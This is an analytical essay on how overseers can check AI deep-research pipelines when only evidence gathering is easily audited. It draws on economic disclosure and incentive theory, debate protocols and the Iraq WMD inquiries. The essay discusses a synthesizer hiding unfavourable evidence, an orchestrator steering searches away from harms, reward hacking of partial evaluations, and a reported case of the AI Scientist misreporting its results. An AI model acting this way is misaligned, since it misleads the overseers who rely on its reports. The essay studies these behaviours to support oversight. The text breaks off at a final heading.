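# Overseeing the model that draws the conclusion when only the evidence gathering can be checked

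## A research pipeline and the parts of it an overseer can check

In a research pipeline, several workers collect evidence on a question, and one person or model reads it and writes the conclusion. Intelligence agencies and the teams that review medical trials work this way. AI companies now sell deep research systems built on the same plan, which search many sources and write a long report with citations.

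Gatherers, who may be people or AI agents, find and report evidence. The synthesizer is the person or model that writes the conclusion from their findings. An overseer then decides whether to rely on that conclusion and can commission audits, which are checks of part of the pipeline by someone who did not produce that part.

The gatherer's work is easier to audit than the synthesizer's. An overseer who has the source can check whether the gatherer copied a figure correctly. It is much harder to check whether the synthesizer weighted that figure correctly among forty others, and that weighting may determine the answer. A clean audit of the gathering therefore has some value, but it is not obvious how much.

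### From question to conclusion

In an invented example, someone asks whether drug X reduces strokes. A person or a model first plans the research by splitting the question into tasks, such as finding the randomised trials, finding studies based on patient records, and looking for harms. Each gatherer then searches, reads, and records what is relevant to its task. Together, the gatherers find three trials, in each of which half the patients received the drug and half received a placebo.

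| Trial | Patients | Strokes on drug X | Strokes on placebo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 4 | 10 | 60% fewer |
| B | 600 | 9 | 15 | 40% fewer |
| C | 12,000 | 240 | 246 | 2% fewer |

The gatherers give the synthesizer their notes but not the papers, and the synthesizer writes an answer from the notes. The note on trial C may give the two stroke counts but omit that a fifth of the patients stopped taking the drug. If the trials are similar enough to combine, the synthesizer can reach a sound answer by adding up their results. There were 253 strokes among 6,500 patients on the drug and 271 among 6,500 on placebo, or 7% fewer on the drug. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, runs from 21% fewer strokes to 10% more. The trials therefore do not establish a benefit, but they are consistent with a modest one.

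### Anthropic's Research feature

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, launched a deep research system called Research in April 2025. In the launch post, *Claude takes research to new places* (2025), the company promised "easy-to-check citations so you can trust Claude's findings". The inference from checkable citations to trustworthy findings needs an argument.

Two months later, Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) explained how the system worked. A lead agent plans the research and starts three to five subagents in parallel. In a deep research system, this lead agent is the orchestrator, which assigns the work and usually writes the report. Each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Anthropic's engineers learned this when short instructions failed. Told to "research the semiconductor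 shortage", one subagent investigated the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

The subagents search, judge what they find, and condense it for the lead agent. The lead agent reads the condensed findings, decides whether to send out more subagents, and writes the report once it has enough information. A separate CitationAgent then goes through the finished report and the documents to find where citations belong.

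Subagents condense what they read because together they can read far more than would fit in one model's context. The lead agent therefore weighs summaries, and it can't see what a subagent cut unless it sends a subagent back for it. Anthropic recommends that subagents save some kinds of output to files and pass the lead agent a reference, to avoid a "game of telephone". Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) similarly warns that when agents condense their own long sessions, every round of summarising loses detail.

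The CitationAgent starts work after the conclusion has been written. It can find a passage to cite for the sentence about trial C, but its job does not include checking whether the report should have given trial C more weight.

The company's published grading criteria did not cover that question either. A language model scored each report on whether its claims matched the sources, whether the cited sources matched the claims, whether it covered everything the user had requested, whether it drew on good sources, and whether the agents used their tools sensibly. A report that gave trials A, B and C equal weight could score well on all five. The engineers found this grading method especially effective when a question had a clear answer, such as which drug companies have the three largest research budgets. On an internal test, the multi-agent system beat a single agent by 90.2%, and the engineers'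 example was a search task, listing the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The result is decent evidence that parallel subagents gather information well, but it gives an overseer little evidence of how well the lead agent weighs what they find.

Anthropic may have changed Research since then, and it has certainly changed the models. Its *Release notes* show that it removed Claude Opus 4, the lead agent in the 2025 tests, from its apps in January 2026. The notes from August 2025 to 12 November 2026 don't mention a new design for Research. This is weak evidence that the design survives, because companies don't announce every internal change. Anthropic's help page, *Use research on Claude*, still listed the feature in mid-2026 and repeated the launch promise about citations word for word.

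A second tool adds something clearly new, a check in the middle of the process. Anthropic's documentation for its programming tool, Claude Code, describes a command named /deep-research that cross-checks the claims it gathers and drops those that fail before the report reaches the user. A developer's blog post from June 2026, *Trying Dynamic Workflow in Claude Code*, reproduces the command's script as it was then. Five agents search from different angles. Others read about 15 sources and extract up to five claims from each, with a supporting quotation. Each of the 25 top-ranked claims then goes to three verifiers, which are instructed to try to refute it, and is dropped if two of them do. A final agent merges the remaining claims, gives each finding a confidence level and writes the summary. The script ends without checking that agent's conclusion, so all 75 verdicts in a full run are on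 gathered claims.

Under the rule for confidence levels, a finding earns "high" if it rests on several primary sources and unanimous votes. The verifiers search for contrary evidence, so they might well reject a sweeping claim such as "drug X prevents strokes". But they would accept true, narrow claims about what happened in trial A and in trial B. The last agent could then report with high confidence that drug X reduces strokes, even though the verifiers voted only on whether two numbers match their papers.

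### Why gathered items are easier to check

A gathered item, such as "Trial B: 9 strokes on the drug, 15 on placebo", is small enough to check by comparing it with one paper. The item is correct if it matches the paper, and a second checker who repeats the comparison should get the same result.

Software can do part of the checking. Anthropic's *Citations* describes a feature that links a model's answers to passages in documents the user supplies. The feature guarantees that every citation points to a real place in those documents. A reader, human or machine, must still judge whether the passage supports the claim, but that task has clear limits, so a script can give it to three verifiers and count their votes. A user can run the same kind of check on finished text. Tuggle and Chan (2026), in *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, use parallel verifier and skeptic subagents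 to check a draft investor update against its source documents. This check happens after the synthesis but still proceeds one claim at a time.

People who review the sources as a set can also notice when an agent selects poor ones. Human testers at Anthropic noticed that early agents kept choosing content farms, which are sites written to rank high in search engines, over academic papers and authoritative personal blogs. Adding guidance on source quality to the agents' prompts helped fix the problem.

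None of this makes gathering reliable by itself. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) points out that search tools that match texts by similarity return papers mentioning treatment X and symptom Y whether they show that the treatment works, show that it fails, or concern something else. A gatherer can easily file the wrong paper under "evidence for", but a checker who opens the paper will see the mistake.

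Checking the gathered items cannot reveal an item that nobody fetched. Suppose a trial D with 6,000 patients, in which 150 people on drug X had strokes, against 120 on placebo. Adding it to trials A, B and C would change the combined result from 7% fewer strokes on drug X to 3% more, yet every figure for those three trials would still pass inspection. Missing evidence is a gathering error, just as a false, misreported or irrelevant item is, but an overseer can find it only by searching again. Pipelines also lose items after finding them. In the /deep-research script, five claims from each of 15 sources would make 75 candidates for 25 places, and a model's rating of each claim as central, supporting or tangential largely decides which ones go forward. The rest reach neither the verifiers nor the synthesizer.

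### Why the conclusion is harder to check

To check 25 gathered claims, an overseer makes 25 comparisons with sources. But those claims form 300 pairs, and any pair might conflict, overlap, or describe the same patients. The synthesizer has to notice when this happens and decide what it implies for the answer.

No source establishes how much trial C should count against trials A and B. If a paper had already settled this, the user could have read it. Competent reviewers may disagree over whether the three trials are similar enough to combine at all, so a second opinion that differs from the first does not show which is wrong.

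The faults also tend to be omissions. An auditor who starts from the sentences of a report has no sentence to flag when the problem is a trial that the report never mentions. Rasheed and colleagues say the real effort in verifying such reports lies in tracing which passage supports which sentence, what the agent ignored, and where the evidence conflicts. Adding a reviewer agent helps somewhat, because Anthropic's engineers report that Claude tends to favour its own results when it judges them. But Rasheed and colleagues observe that reviewer agents often work from the same body of evidence as the writer, so they test whether a report is consistent with itself.

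One reported case involves The AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana that runs machine-learning experiments and writes them up. The task was to reduce the computation needed to train a neural network while keeping its accuracy. The agent's new method raised accuracy but used more computation. The finished paper presented this as improved training efficiency, with accuracy as the main evidence. The agent had both measurements, but anyone who checked only the accuracy figures would have found nothing wrong.

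### Four forms of synthesis error

A synthesis error is a conclusion that the gathered evidence does not warrant. It can take four forms, all of which can arise from the three stroke trials alone.

- Invention is a conclusion with nothing gathered behind it: "Drug X works best in people over 75", when no note gives results by age.
- Omission leaves out gathered evidence that would have changed the conclusion: "Drug X roughly halves strokes", from trials A and B alone.
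- Wrong weighting gives some of the evidence more or less influence than it deserves: "Drug X cuts strokes by a third", from an average in which 400 patients count as much as 12,000.
- Overstated certainty claims more confidence than the evidence allows: "Drug X reduces strokes by 7%", with no word about the interval.

An ordinary citation check has a fair chance of catching invention, because the auditor will look for a supporting passage and find none. The other three can get past it. For example, a report might read: "In trial A, patients on the drug had 60% fewer strokes. In trial B they had 40% fewer, and in trial C, the largest, 2% fewer. On average, therefore, the drug cuts strokes by about a third."

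The first three statements each carry a correct citation, and the arithmetic is also correct, since 60, 40 and 2 average 34. The conclusion is still about five times too large, because trial A gets a third of the weight in that average but had only 14 of the 524 strokes. This report would get a perfect score on citation recall, a common measure of the share of claims needing a citation that their cited sources support. How often real systems make this kind of error has to be measured, and researchers have begun to trace errors in AI reports to the agent that made them.

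### Intelligence agencies and systematic reviews

The same roles exist in older institutions with longer records of failure. In an intelligence agency, the gatherers are collectors, who run informants, intercept messages and take satellite pictures. The synthesizers are analysts, who write estimates. An estimate opens with its key judgments, a short list of conclusions, as the 2002 American estimate on Iraq's weapons did.

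A systematic review is a study that uses stated rules to find, appraise and combine all the research on a question. The search and data extraction (copying the relevant numbers out of each study) are the gathering, and the conclusions are the synthesis. A second team can check the gathering by rerunning the search, extracting the numbers again and comparing the two sets line by line. To check the conclusion about whether drug X works, the second team would have to weigh the evidence for itself.

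## Theory: what checking some of the evidence can guarantee

A second team that weighs the evidence independently costs far more than a checker who compares figures with papers. An overseer with a limited budget needs to know how useful the cheaper check can be, and simple arithmetic gives an upper limit.

### Error rates at two stages

Suppose bad evidence gathering makes 10% of a pipeline's conclusions wrong, bad synthesis makes 20% wrong, and the two problems occur independently. These rates are invented, though benchmarks can measure real ones. A conclusion is sound only if it has neither problem, so 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of conclusions are sound and the other 28% are wrong.

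| Change to the pipeline | Gathering spoils | Synthesis spoils | Wrong conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 20% | 28% |
| Audit catches four in five gathering errors | 2% | 20% | 21.6% |
| Audit catches every gathering error | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Synthesis error halves | 10% | 10% | 19% |

A perfect audit of gathering lowers the share of wrong conclusions by 8 percentage points, while halving the synthesis error rate lowers it by 9. If g and s are the error rates for gathering and synthesis, the share of wrong conclusions is g + s − gs, so improving gathering alone cannot bring it below s.

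Auditing the evidence gathering may still be the better choice. An overseer can do it today, whereas nobody may know how to halve the synthesis error. Small error rates in individual claims also add up. If a conclusion needs 25 gathered claims to be right and each is wrong 1% of the time, 22% of conclusions will rest on at least one false claim.

Real pipelines probably violate the independence assumption, because a question with scattered, contradictory sources is hard both to research and to answer. If bad gathering affected only questions that the synthesizer would have got wrong anyway, 20% of conclusions would be wrong both before and after the audit. If the two kinds of error never affected the same question, 30% would be wrong before the audit, and a perfect audit would reduce that to 20%.

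Bad evidence may also cause bad synthesis. If the synthesizer errs on 15% of the questions with sound evidence and 65% of those with spoiled evidence, its overall error rate is still 20%, but 23.5% of conclusions are wrong. A perfect audit of the gathering would reduce that to 15%, while halving the synthesizer's error rate would reduce it to about 17%, so money becomes better spent on gathering.

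The audit might even make the synthesis worse. In the original example, the audit's whole benefit disappears if the synthesizer's error rate rises from 20% to 28% because it takes less care once someone else is checking the facts. To apply this arithmetic to a real pipeline, an overseer has to measure the synthesizer's error rate on evidence known to be sound, both with and without the audit.

### When a sceptical reader can force full disclosure

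The arithmetic assumes that errors are accidental, but a synthesizer may leave evidence out because the report is more persuasive without it. For example, an analyst may want a policy to go ahead, and a model may have learned in training that users prefer confident answers. Economists study such cases as disclosure games, in which a speaker can hide evidence but cannot forge it. A synthesizer is in roughly that position when an overseer checks every citation.

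In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) analysed a salesman who holds data about a product and wants to sell as much of it as possible. Suppose the product's quality is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100, and the salesman can prove what it is. If all salesmen kept quiet, buyers would assume the average, 50. A salesman whose product scores above 50 would therefore show the proof. Buyers would then take silence to mean a score between 0 and 50, or 25 on average, so salesmen with scores above 25 would show their proof too. The same reasoning repeats until buyers take silence to mean the worst possible product. Milgrom proved that full disclosure is the only outcome when buyers respond sensibly to every report they might hear.

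The proof works only if the buyer can detect concealment. Milgrom points out that the buyer must be able to verify statements like "I have reported everything I know" as well as the product data.

*Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games* (Rappoport, 2025) studies receivers who are unsure what evidence the sender holds. In the simplest case, which goes back to Dye (1985), a salesman may have no test result and cannot prove that he has none. If half of all salesmen have a result, those with a result below about 41 stay silent. The silent group then mixes salesmen with no result, whose products average 50, and salesmen hiding one, whose products average about 21. Buyers can't tell them apart, so they assume the group's average of about 41, which benefits the salesmen with the worst products.

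If buyers think that 90% of salesmen have a result, the cut-off falls to 24. Rappoport proves more generally that a sender always does worse with a receiver who expects more evidence, whatever that receiver's preferences. The paper cites research in which jurors who knew more about forensics were less likely to convict on the same evidence.

In a research pipeline, the overseer can often find out what evidence the synthesizer had by keeping a log. Claude Code's /deep-research command sends up to 25 claims to its verifiers. If it saves the list of claims that passed, anyone can compare that list with the report and see what the synthesizer left out. Records of the evidence gathering are therefore useful for finding omissions even when every figure in them is correct.

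A log of findings can't show which searches were never run. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) studies this problem using a sender who privately chooses which experiments to run and then which results to show, and it treats these choices as two separate ways to mislead. An orchestrator can mislead in both ways, since it assigns the searches and writes the report. If it sends subagents to look for benefits of drug X and none to look for harms, it will have no evidence of harm to hide. The overseer therefore needs the search instructions as well as the results.

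Overseers also have limited time. In a second version of Milgrom's game, the buyer can take in only k of the salesman's N pieces of data, and the salesman shows the k most favourable. A buyer who knows N can allow for this by assuming that the hidden items are no better than the worst one shown, but a buyer who doesn't know N can't make this correction. If studies produced scores at random between 0 and 1, the best three of 30 would average about 0.94, while the scores would average about 0.5 if only three studies existed.

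Adding a second speaker does not always solve the problem. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) asked whether competition between interested parties brings out the relevant information. They found that a sophisticated, well-informed decision maker may not need competition, and that competition is not generally enough to protect one who lacks those advantages. It helps more when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Two copies of one model, trained on the same scores, are unlikely to meet that condition unless someone gives them opposing goals.

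Making checks easier can also make reports vaguer. *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (2025) models a sender who addresses many receivers, each of whom decides whether verification is worth the effort. When verification becomes easier, the sender's best report becomes less informative, because extreme claims prompt receivers to check. A synthesizer that has learned to avoid failed checks might similarly write safe claims that tell the reader almost nothing, such as "drug X may affect stroke risk".

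These results all concern omitted evidence. In Milgrom's game, full disclosure is all the buyer needs, because he works out for himself what the data imply about quality. An overseer often relies on the synthesizer to work out what the evidence implies. The report that concluded that drug X cuts strokes by a third was faulty even though it disclosed all three trials it averaged.

The results also assume that the speaker has something to gain. If a careless synthesizer drops evidence at random, the overseer would be wrong to infer that all the missing evidence is unfavorable.

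### Checking one aspect of a case

A listener who can verify only part of a case might let the speaker choose which part. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) worked out when this is a good idea. Their speaker knows the whole case, may say anything, and always wants the listener to accept it. The listener wants to accept only justified cases and can check only one aspect. In one of their examples, an employer has time to interview just one of a job candidate's two previous employers.

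In their main numerical example, a case has two aspects, each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The speaker's claim is true if the two values add up to at least 1. The possible cases form a square with sides of length 1, and the claim is true above one diagonal and false below it. The probability of an error is the area of the part of the square where the listener decides wrongly.

First suppose that the listener ignores the speaker and always checks the first aspect. If its value is a, the claim is true with probability a, because the second value must be at least 1 − a for the claim to be true. The listener should therefore accept when a is at least 1/2. The false claims the listener accepts form a triangle with two sides of length 1/2 and area 1/8. The true claims the listener rejects form another triangle of the same size, so the total error is 1/4.

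Now suppose the speaker picks the aspect, and the listener accepts only if its value is at least 2/3. The errors fall into three triangles, each with two sides of length 1/3 and an area of 1/18.

- True claims fail when both values are below 2/3 but add up to at least 1, as with 0.6 and 0.6.
- False claims pass when the first value is at least 2/3 and the second is too small, as with 0.9 and 0.05.
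- False claims also pass when the second value is at least 2/3 and the first is too small.

The total is 3/18, or 1/6. To see why 2/3 is the best bar, let the bar be z. The triangle of rejected true claims has area (2z − 1)²/2, and the two triangles of accepted false claims have a combined area of (1 − z)². Raising the bar enlarges the first area at a rate of 2(2z − 1) and shrinks the combined area at a rate of 2(1 − z). The total is smallest where these rates are equal, which is at z = 2/3.

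| Listener's rule | False claims accepted | True claims rejected | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a fixed aspect, accept at 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Speaker picks, accept at 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Speaker picks, accept at 2/3 | 1/9 | 1/18 | 1/6 |

Letting the speaker choose which evidence is checked helps only if the listener also raises the threshold for accepting a claim. A listener who keeps the threshold at 1/2 does no better overall than before and accepts twice as many false claims.

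No rule can bring the probability of error below 1/6. Take a true case with values 0.6 and 0.6, and two false ones, 0.6 with 0.3 and 0.3 with 0.6. The speaker can say the same thing in all three. The listener must either reject the true case or accept it after checking at most one value, and at least one of the false cases will pass the same check. The error probabilities of the three cases therefore add up to at least 1. Glazer and Rubinstein pack the square of possible value pairs with non-overlapping triples of this kind and show that the total error probability is at least 1/6, even if the listener chooses which value to check at random.

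An overseer could therefore reasonably ask a synthesizer for its strongest evidence, as long as that evidence has to meet a higher standard than an item the overseer picked. Even under the best rule, though, the listener accepts 5/9 of all cases, and one in five of those is false. In every one of these mistakes, the listener checked a value and found it to be correct. Trial A is the equivalent for drug X, since its 60% reduction in strokes is a real result but weak evidence about the whole.

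The example also makes the task easier for the listener, who sees half of the evidence and knows how likely each value is. If there were forty aspects and the claim were that they average at least 1/2, a listener who checked one fixed aspect would err about 45% of the time, barely better than tossing a coin.

Random spot checks are no better than a fixed check in the two-aspect example. If the speaker must report both values and the listener checks one at random, a speaker with a false case can report one value honestly and inflate the other. The listener misses the inflated value half the time, and half of all cases are false, so the error is again 1/4.

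For other claims, random checks work best. In another example from Glazer and Rubinstein, a lawyer claims that two witnesses contradict each other, and the judge can investigate only one of them. If each testimony has three equally likely versions, the judge errs in 1/6 of cases with a random check and in 2/9 with the best rule without randomness. If the lawyer claims that the two testimonies agree, no single check helps, and the judge can do no better than reject every such claim. Many conclusions in a synthesis depend on whether sources agree or conflict, and checking one source cannot settle that.

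### Rewarding measured work

An audit can also change how well the synthesizer does its job. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. They start from the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics expected this to make teachers drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

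Suppose the employer pays a rate α₁ for measured performance on task 1 and cannot measure task 2. The worker adds effort to each task until the cost of a little more equals the pay for it. If C₁ and C₂ are those marginal costs, then α₁ = C₁ and 0 = C₂. The worker still does some of task 2, because people will do some work without extra pay. But if effort on task 1 makes task 2 more tiring, a higher α₁ increases effort on task 1 and pushes C₂ above zero, so the worker cuts back on task 2 until C₂ returns to zero.

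The best rate for the employer is

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ and B₂ are what the employer gains from a little more effort on tasks 1 and 2. C₁₂ is how much effort on one task raises the marginal cost of effort on the other. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how fast each task's marginal cost rises with effort on that task. The numerator subtracts the harm to task 2. The denominator lowers the rate when the measurement is noisy (σ₁²) and the worker dislikes risk (r).

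In a simple case with perfect measurement, C₁₁ = C₂₂ = 1 and C₁₂ = 0.5, every two units of effort that the reward adds to the measured task take one unit away from the other. If both tasks are equally valuable, the best rate is half of B₁. If the unmeasured task is worth twice as much, the best rate is zero. An overseer who values sound weighing twice as much as accurate citations should therefore not reward accurate citations at all, even though the citation check is flawless.

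The result reverses if the tasks help each other. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) explains that economists call tasks substitutes when effort on one raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and complements when it lowers that cost. Reading a trial closely enough to cite it correctly may make the trial easier to weigh. Then C₁₂ is negative, and rewarding citations improves the synthesis too. The theory does not determine whether the tasks in a given pipeline are substitutes or complements.

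Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that an employer with two workers should give the easily measured tasks to one and the hard-to-measure tasks to the other. A pipeline divides the work this way when subagents gather evidence and an orchestrator writes the conclusion. The overseer can then reward accurate gathering without drawing effort away from synthesis. But if one model fills both roles and a developer trains it mainly on citation scores, the training may also affect its synthesis.

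A trained model earns no wage and bears no financial risk, so parts of the equation don't apply to it, but the competition for limited effort may. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a model that divides a fixed amount of computation among N dimensions of quality, of which the evaluation covers only K. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the evaluation drives the model's behaviour in place of the developer's actual aims. A dimension worth w to the developer has a weight of λr + (1 − λ)w in that behaviour if the evaluation covers it and training gives it a reward r, but only (1 − λ)w if the evaluation leaves it out.

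Suppose there are two equally valuable dimensions, citations and weighing, with r = w = 1 and λ = 0.5, and the evaluation covers only citations. The model then puts a weight of 1 on citations and 0.5 on weighing. If quality grows with the square root of effort, it spends 80% of its effort on citations and 20% on weighing, although an even split would be best. Wang and Huang prove that in this theoretical model, dimensions outside the evaluation never receive more than their ideal share of effort, and usually receive less.

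This reasoning applies when scores on checkable work feed back into training, or when a company uses them to choose between versions of a model. It does not apply when a user checks the citations in a finished report and tells nobody, because that check cannot change the model. Wang and Huang also exclude cases where the evaluation covers every dimension or where the model does not respond to evaluation.

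Wang and Huang say that no alignment researcher should deny their axioms, but their proof also assumes that effort on one dimension does nothing for the others. That assumption is doubtful for reading and weighing evidence. They accept that links between dimensions soften the effect, but argue that some distortion will remain. The shortfall is also relative to the best use of the same computation, so a later model with more computation could weigh evidence better than its predecessor and still fall short by this measure.

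Their claim about agents with many tools fits research pipelines better. Any two tools can interact, so the number of things that can go wrong grows roughly with the square of the number of tools, while evaluation budgets usually grow more slowly. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and twenty form 190. The number of pairs of gathered claims grows in the same way.

One reply is to have a grader give the whole report a single score. In Wang and Huang's model, a score equal to the developer's true objective would produce the ideal allocation, so their objection that a single score covers only one dimension is unconvincing. But nobody can compute that score for a synthesis.

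Developers usually combine several scores they can compute. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) defines hacking of such a combination as the case where the behaviour with the best combined score is worse, by the true criterion, than some alternative with a lower combined score. This makes hacking a property of the combination, not of any single score, so Anthropic's five criteria for grading its Research reports could each be sensible and still allow hacking when added up.

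### Breaking an argument into checkable steps

Another approach is to make the synthesis itself checkable. In 2022, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, a non-profit research lab, argued for supervising how an AI system reaches its answers rather than the outcomes. Developers would build the system from steps that people can understand and would supervise each step, instead of training it end to end to produce final answers that score well. This matters most for questions whose answers nobody can score in time, such as whether a policy will work over twenty years.

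Applied to drug X, process supervision would make deciding how much trial C should count a separate step, with written reasons that a person could read and dispute. This is better than a report that never mentions the choice, but it does not guarantee that the conclusion is correct. Someone must also check that the steps cover the whole question and that the system combined their results properly, which is itself a smaller synthesis.

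Small errors can also build up across steps that all look acceptable. Suppose an estimate is the product of forty judgements, each 2% too high. A reviewer would probably accept every one of them, but the final figure would be 2.2 times the correct value. Trials of decomposition with people and models can show how often this happens.

Debate relies on an opponent to find the bad step. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a person judges. In the recursive version, debater A splits the question into smaller ones and answers each. Debater B picks an answer to challenge, and the debate continues on that part until it reaches something the judge can decide. If B can always find the flaw, the judge needs to check only one short chain of steps, however long the full argument is.

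In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described one way this can fail, called the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) explains that debater A can split a question into smaller ones so that exactly one of the smaller answers is wrong and neither debater can feasibly work out which.

Testing whether a number is prime is one example. Suppose x is the product of two enormous primes, and A claims that x is prime. A divides the possible factors up to the square root of x into 100 ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Ninety-nine of these claims are true. B can use a fast test to learn that x is not prime, but the test does not reveal a factor, and finding one could be infeasible for any computer. If the judge will accept only a factor as proof, B has to guess which range contains one. The guess is right 1% of the time, and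 A can then divide that range into 100 smaller ranges.

The overseer can check any basic step here with a single division, which tests one possible factor. But they can't check the whole argument, because there are too many steps and nothing indicates where to look. If they sample steps at random, they will almost certainly find that every sampled step is correct.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* changes B's task from finding the false claim to estimating the probability that each claim is true. A, the prover, then has to dispute one of the estimates. In the prime example, B could give each range a 99% chance of containing no factor. Those estimates fit B's belief that exactly one claim is false, and A can't gain by disputing them without knowing which one it is. If A obfuscates again in the next round, B's probability is off by at most 1/q², where q is the number of claims.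 With 100 claims, that is 1 in 10,000 for each, so the errors add up to at most 1%.

Under the protocol's assumptions, an honest debater can win without much more computing power than a dishonest one, so a conclusion can be checked as a whole if its parts can be checked. One assumption, called stability, is that the answer doesn't depend on very small differences in the probabilities. An estimate built from forty slightly generous judgements may well violate it. The debate must also end in a question that the judge can answer correctly, and a judge who doesn't know how much weight to give trial C won't learn that from the protocol.

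## Official inquiries into intelligence assessments

An official inquiry into an intelligence failure examines the whole process, from gathering evidence to drawing conclusions. Investigators can read the raw reports and question the people who weighed them. In the case of Iraq's weapons, they could also compare the conclusion with the truth.

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies concluded in a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment for senior policymakers, that Iraq had biological weapons, probably had stocks of chemical weapons, and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion in 2003, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country and found that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991. It found no significant stocks of biological or chemical weapons.

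The Senate Intelligence Committee reported on the intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons in July 2004, and the WMD Commission, set up by President Bush, followed in March 2005. The commissioners named three main causes in the letter that opens their *Report to the President of the United States* (2005). The agencies had collected little good information, made serious errors in analysing it, and failed to make clear how much of their analysis rested on assumptions. The chapter on Iraq, *Case Study*, traces each judgment back to its evidence.

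### The aluminium tubes

In March 2001, the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes made of a high-strength aluminium alloy. A shipment was seized abroad, which gave them samples to test, so nobody doubted that the tubes existed or what size they were. The dispute was about their purpose. Such tubes can be used as rotors in gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, or as casings for small rockets.

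The CIA believed the tubes were for centrifuges. The Department of Energy, which has the government's main nuclear expertise, thought they were more likely for rockets. Both agreed that the tubes could be used in centrifuges, and the Commission found that this agreement led many analysts to treat them as evidence of what Iraq was actually doing.

The CIA became more confident because conventional weapons experts at the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center judged the tubes a poor choice for rockets. But the tubes had the same alloy and exact dimensions as those in Iraq's own Nasser 81 rocket. Iraq had declared its use of that alloy to inspectors in 1996. The Energy Department had circulated the dimensions in August 2001, but the Center's two main rocket analysts did not know them.

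One CIA officer suggested obtaining the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had probably copied. The CIA rejected the idea in early September 2002 because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges. The synthesizer's confidence in its conclusion had therefore caused an error in evidence gathering.

Tests of whether the tubes would work in centrifuges were more ambiguous. Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that tubes of this diameter could enrich uranium, though inefficiently. Making one bomb a year would require 10,000 to 14,000 machines. Iraq wanted enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000, and the Energy Department pointed out that no country secretly seeking a bomb had ever run so many. Analysts also took the price, up to $17.50 a tube, as a sign of the purchase's importance, but an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 for tubes with looser tolerances.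 The price in the estimate, even if accurate, was therefore not evidence that the tubes were meant for centrifuges.

The agencies wrote in the body of the estimate that a spin test of one tube gave only a rough indication that it would work in a centrifuge. In the key judgments, most of them called Iraq's pursuit of the tubes "compelling evidence" of a revived programme. They also cited Saddam Hussein's personal interest in the purchase. That claim came from one report by a foreign service, and two CIA officers who attended the same meeting remembered the exchange differently. The key judgments did record dissents from the Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau, and the agencies gave the overall nuclear judgment only "moderate confidence".

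The evidence that the tubes were for rockets also had gaps. The Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq had accepted lower-quality tubes for the same rockets, which raised the question of why it wanted such tight specifications. The group attributed the specifications largely to bureaucratic inefficiency and engineers' fear of their superiors.

The Energy Department still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It relied on other evidence, including reports that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger, though no other agency gave those reports significant weight. An overseer counting votes would have counted the department as one more agency in agreement, although the department rejected the majority's main reason. The department's analyst denied any political pressure but told the Commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and disagree.

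### Curveball

The evidence on biological weapons was wrong because its source gave false information. An Iraqi chemical engineer, codenamed Curveball, told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was producing biological agents in mobile laboratories. The service refused to let Americans question him and passed its notes to the Defense HUMINT Service, which handled human sources for the Pentagon. Between January 2000 and September 2001, Defense HUMINT circulated almost 100 reports from him.

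Defense HUMINT did not try to establish whether he was telling the truth. Its officials considered themselves a "conduit" and left the analysts to judge his credibility. CIA analysts found his account plausible because it was detailed and fitted earlier intelligence, and contractors later confirmed that his design would work. These checks showed that someone could build such a laboratory but could not show that Iraq had built one.

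Several warnings about Curveball came before the estimate. In May 2000, an American official who met him noticed that he had a hangover and spoke excellent English, though the foreign service had said he spoke none. In 2001, two foreign services pointed out that satellite images showed a wall across the route he had described for the mobile laboratories. Analysts discounted this, speculating that the wall might be a temporary structure meant to deceive them. In April 2002, another service reported that parts of his behaviour were typical of fabricators, though it still believed much of his account.

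A citation check would have missed the problem, because the sentences about mobile laboratories came from real reports that could have recorded Curveball's words accurately. Someone had to investigate Curveball himself to find the error. In January 2004, the CIA obtained travel records showing that he was outside Iraq when he claimed to have witnessed a fatal accident at a production site. CIA officers finally questioned him that March, and he could not explain the wall. The agency then withdrew his reports.

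Some of those who doubted Curveball did not know how much depended on him. In autumn 2002, a representative of the service handling him told a CIA division chief that Curveball was "crazy" and might be a fabricator. The division chief passed this on but thought it was "no big deal", because he assumed there were other sources. At a December meeting, an operations officer argued against relying on Curveball and an analyst defended him. The official who had called the meeting regarded the analyst as the "master" of the case and deferred to her.

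The division chief said he later warned the CIA's director and deputy director, but both disputed his account. The Commission found no evidence that anyone passed the doubts to Secretary of State Colin Powell, who used Curveball's claims at the United Nations on 5 February 2003. An auditor who vets sources therefore needs to know which ones the conclusion depends on, and the synthesizer is best placed to identify them.

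### From "probably" to "has"

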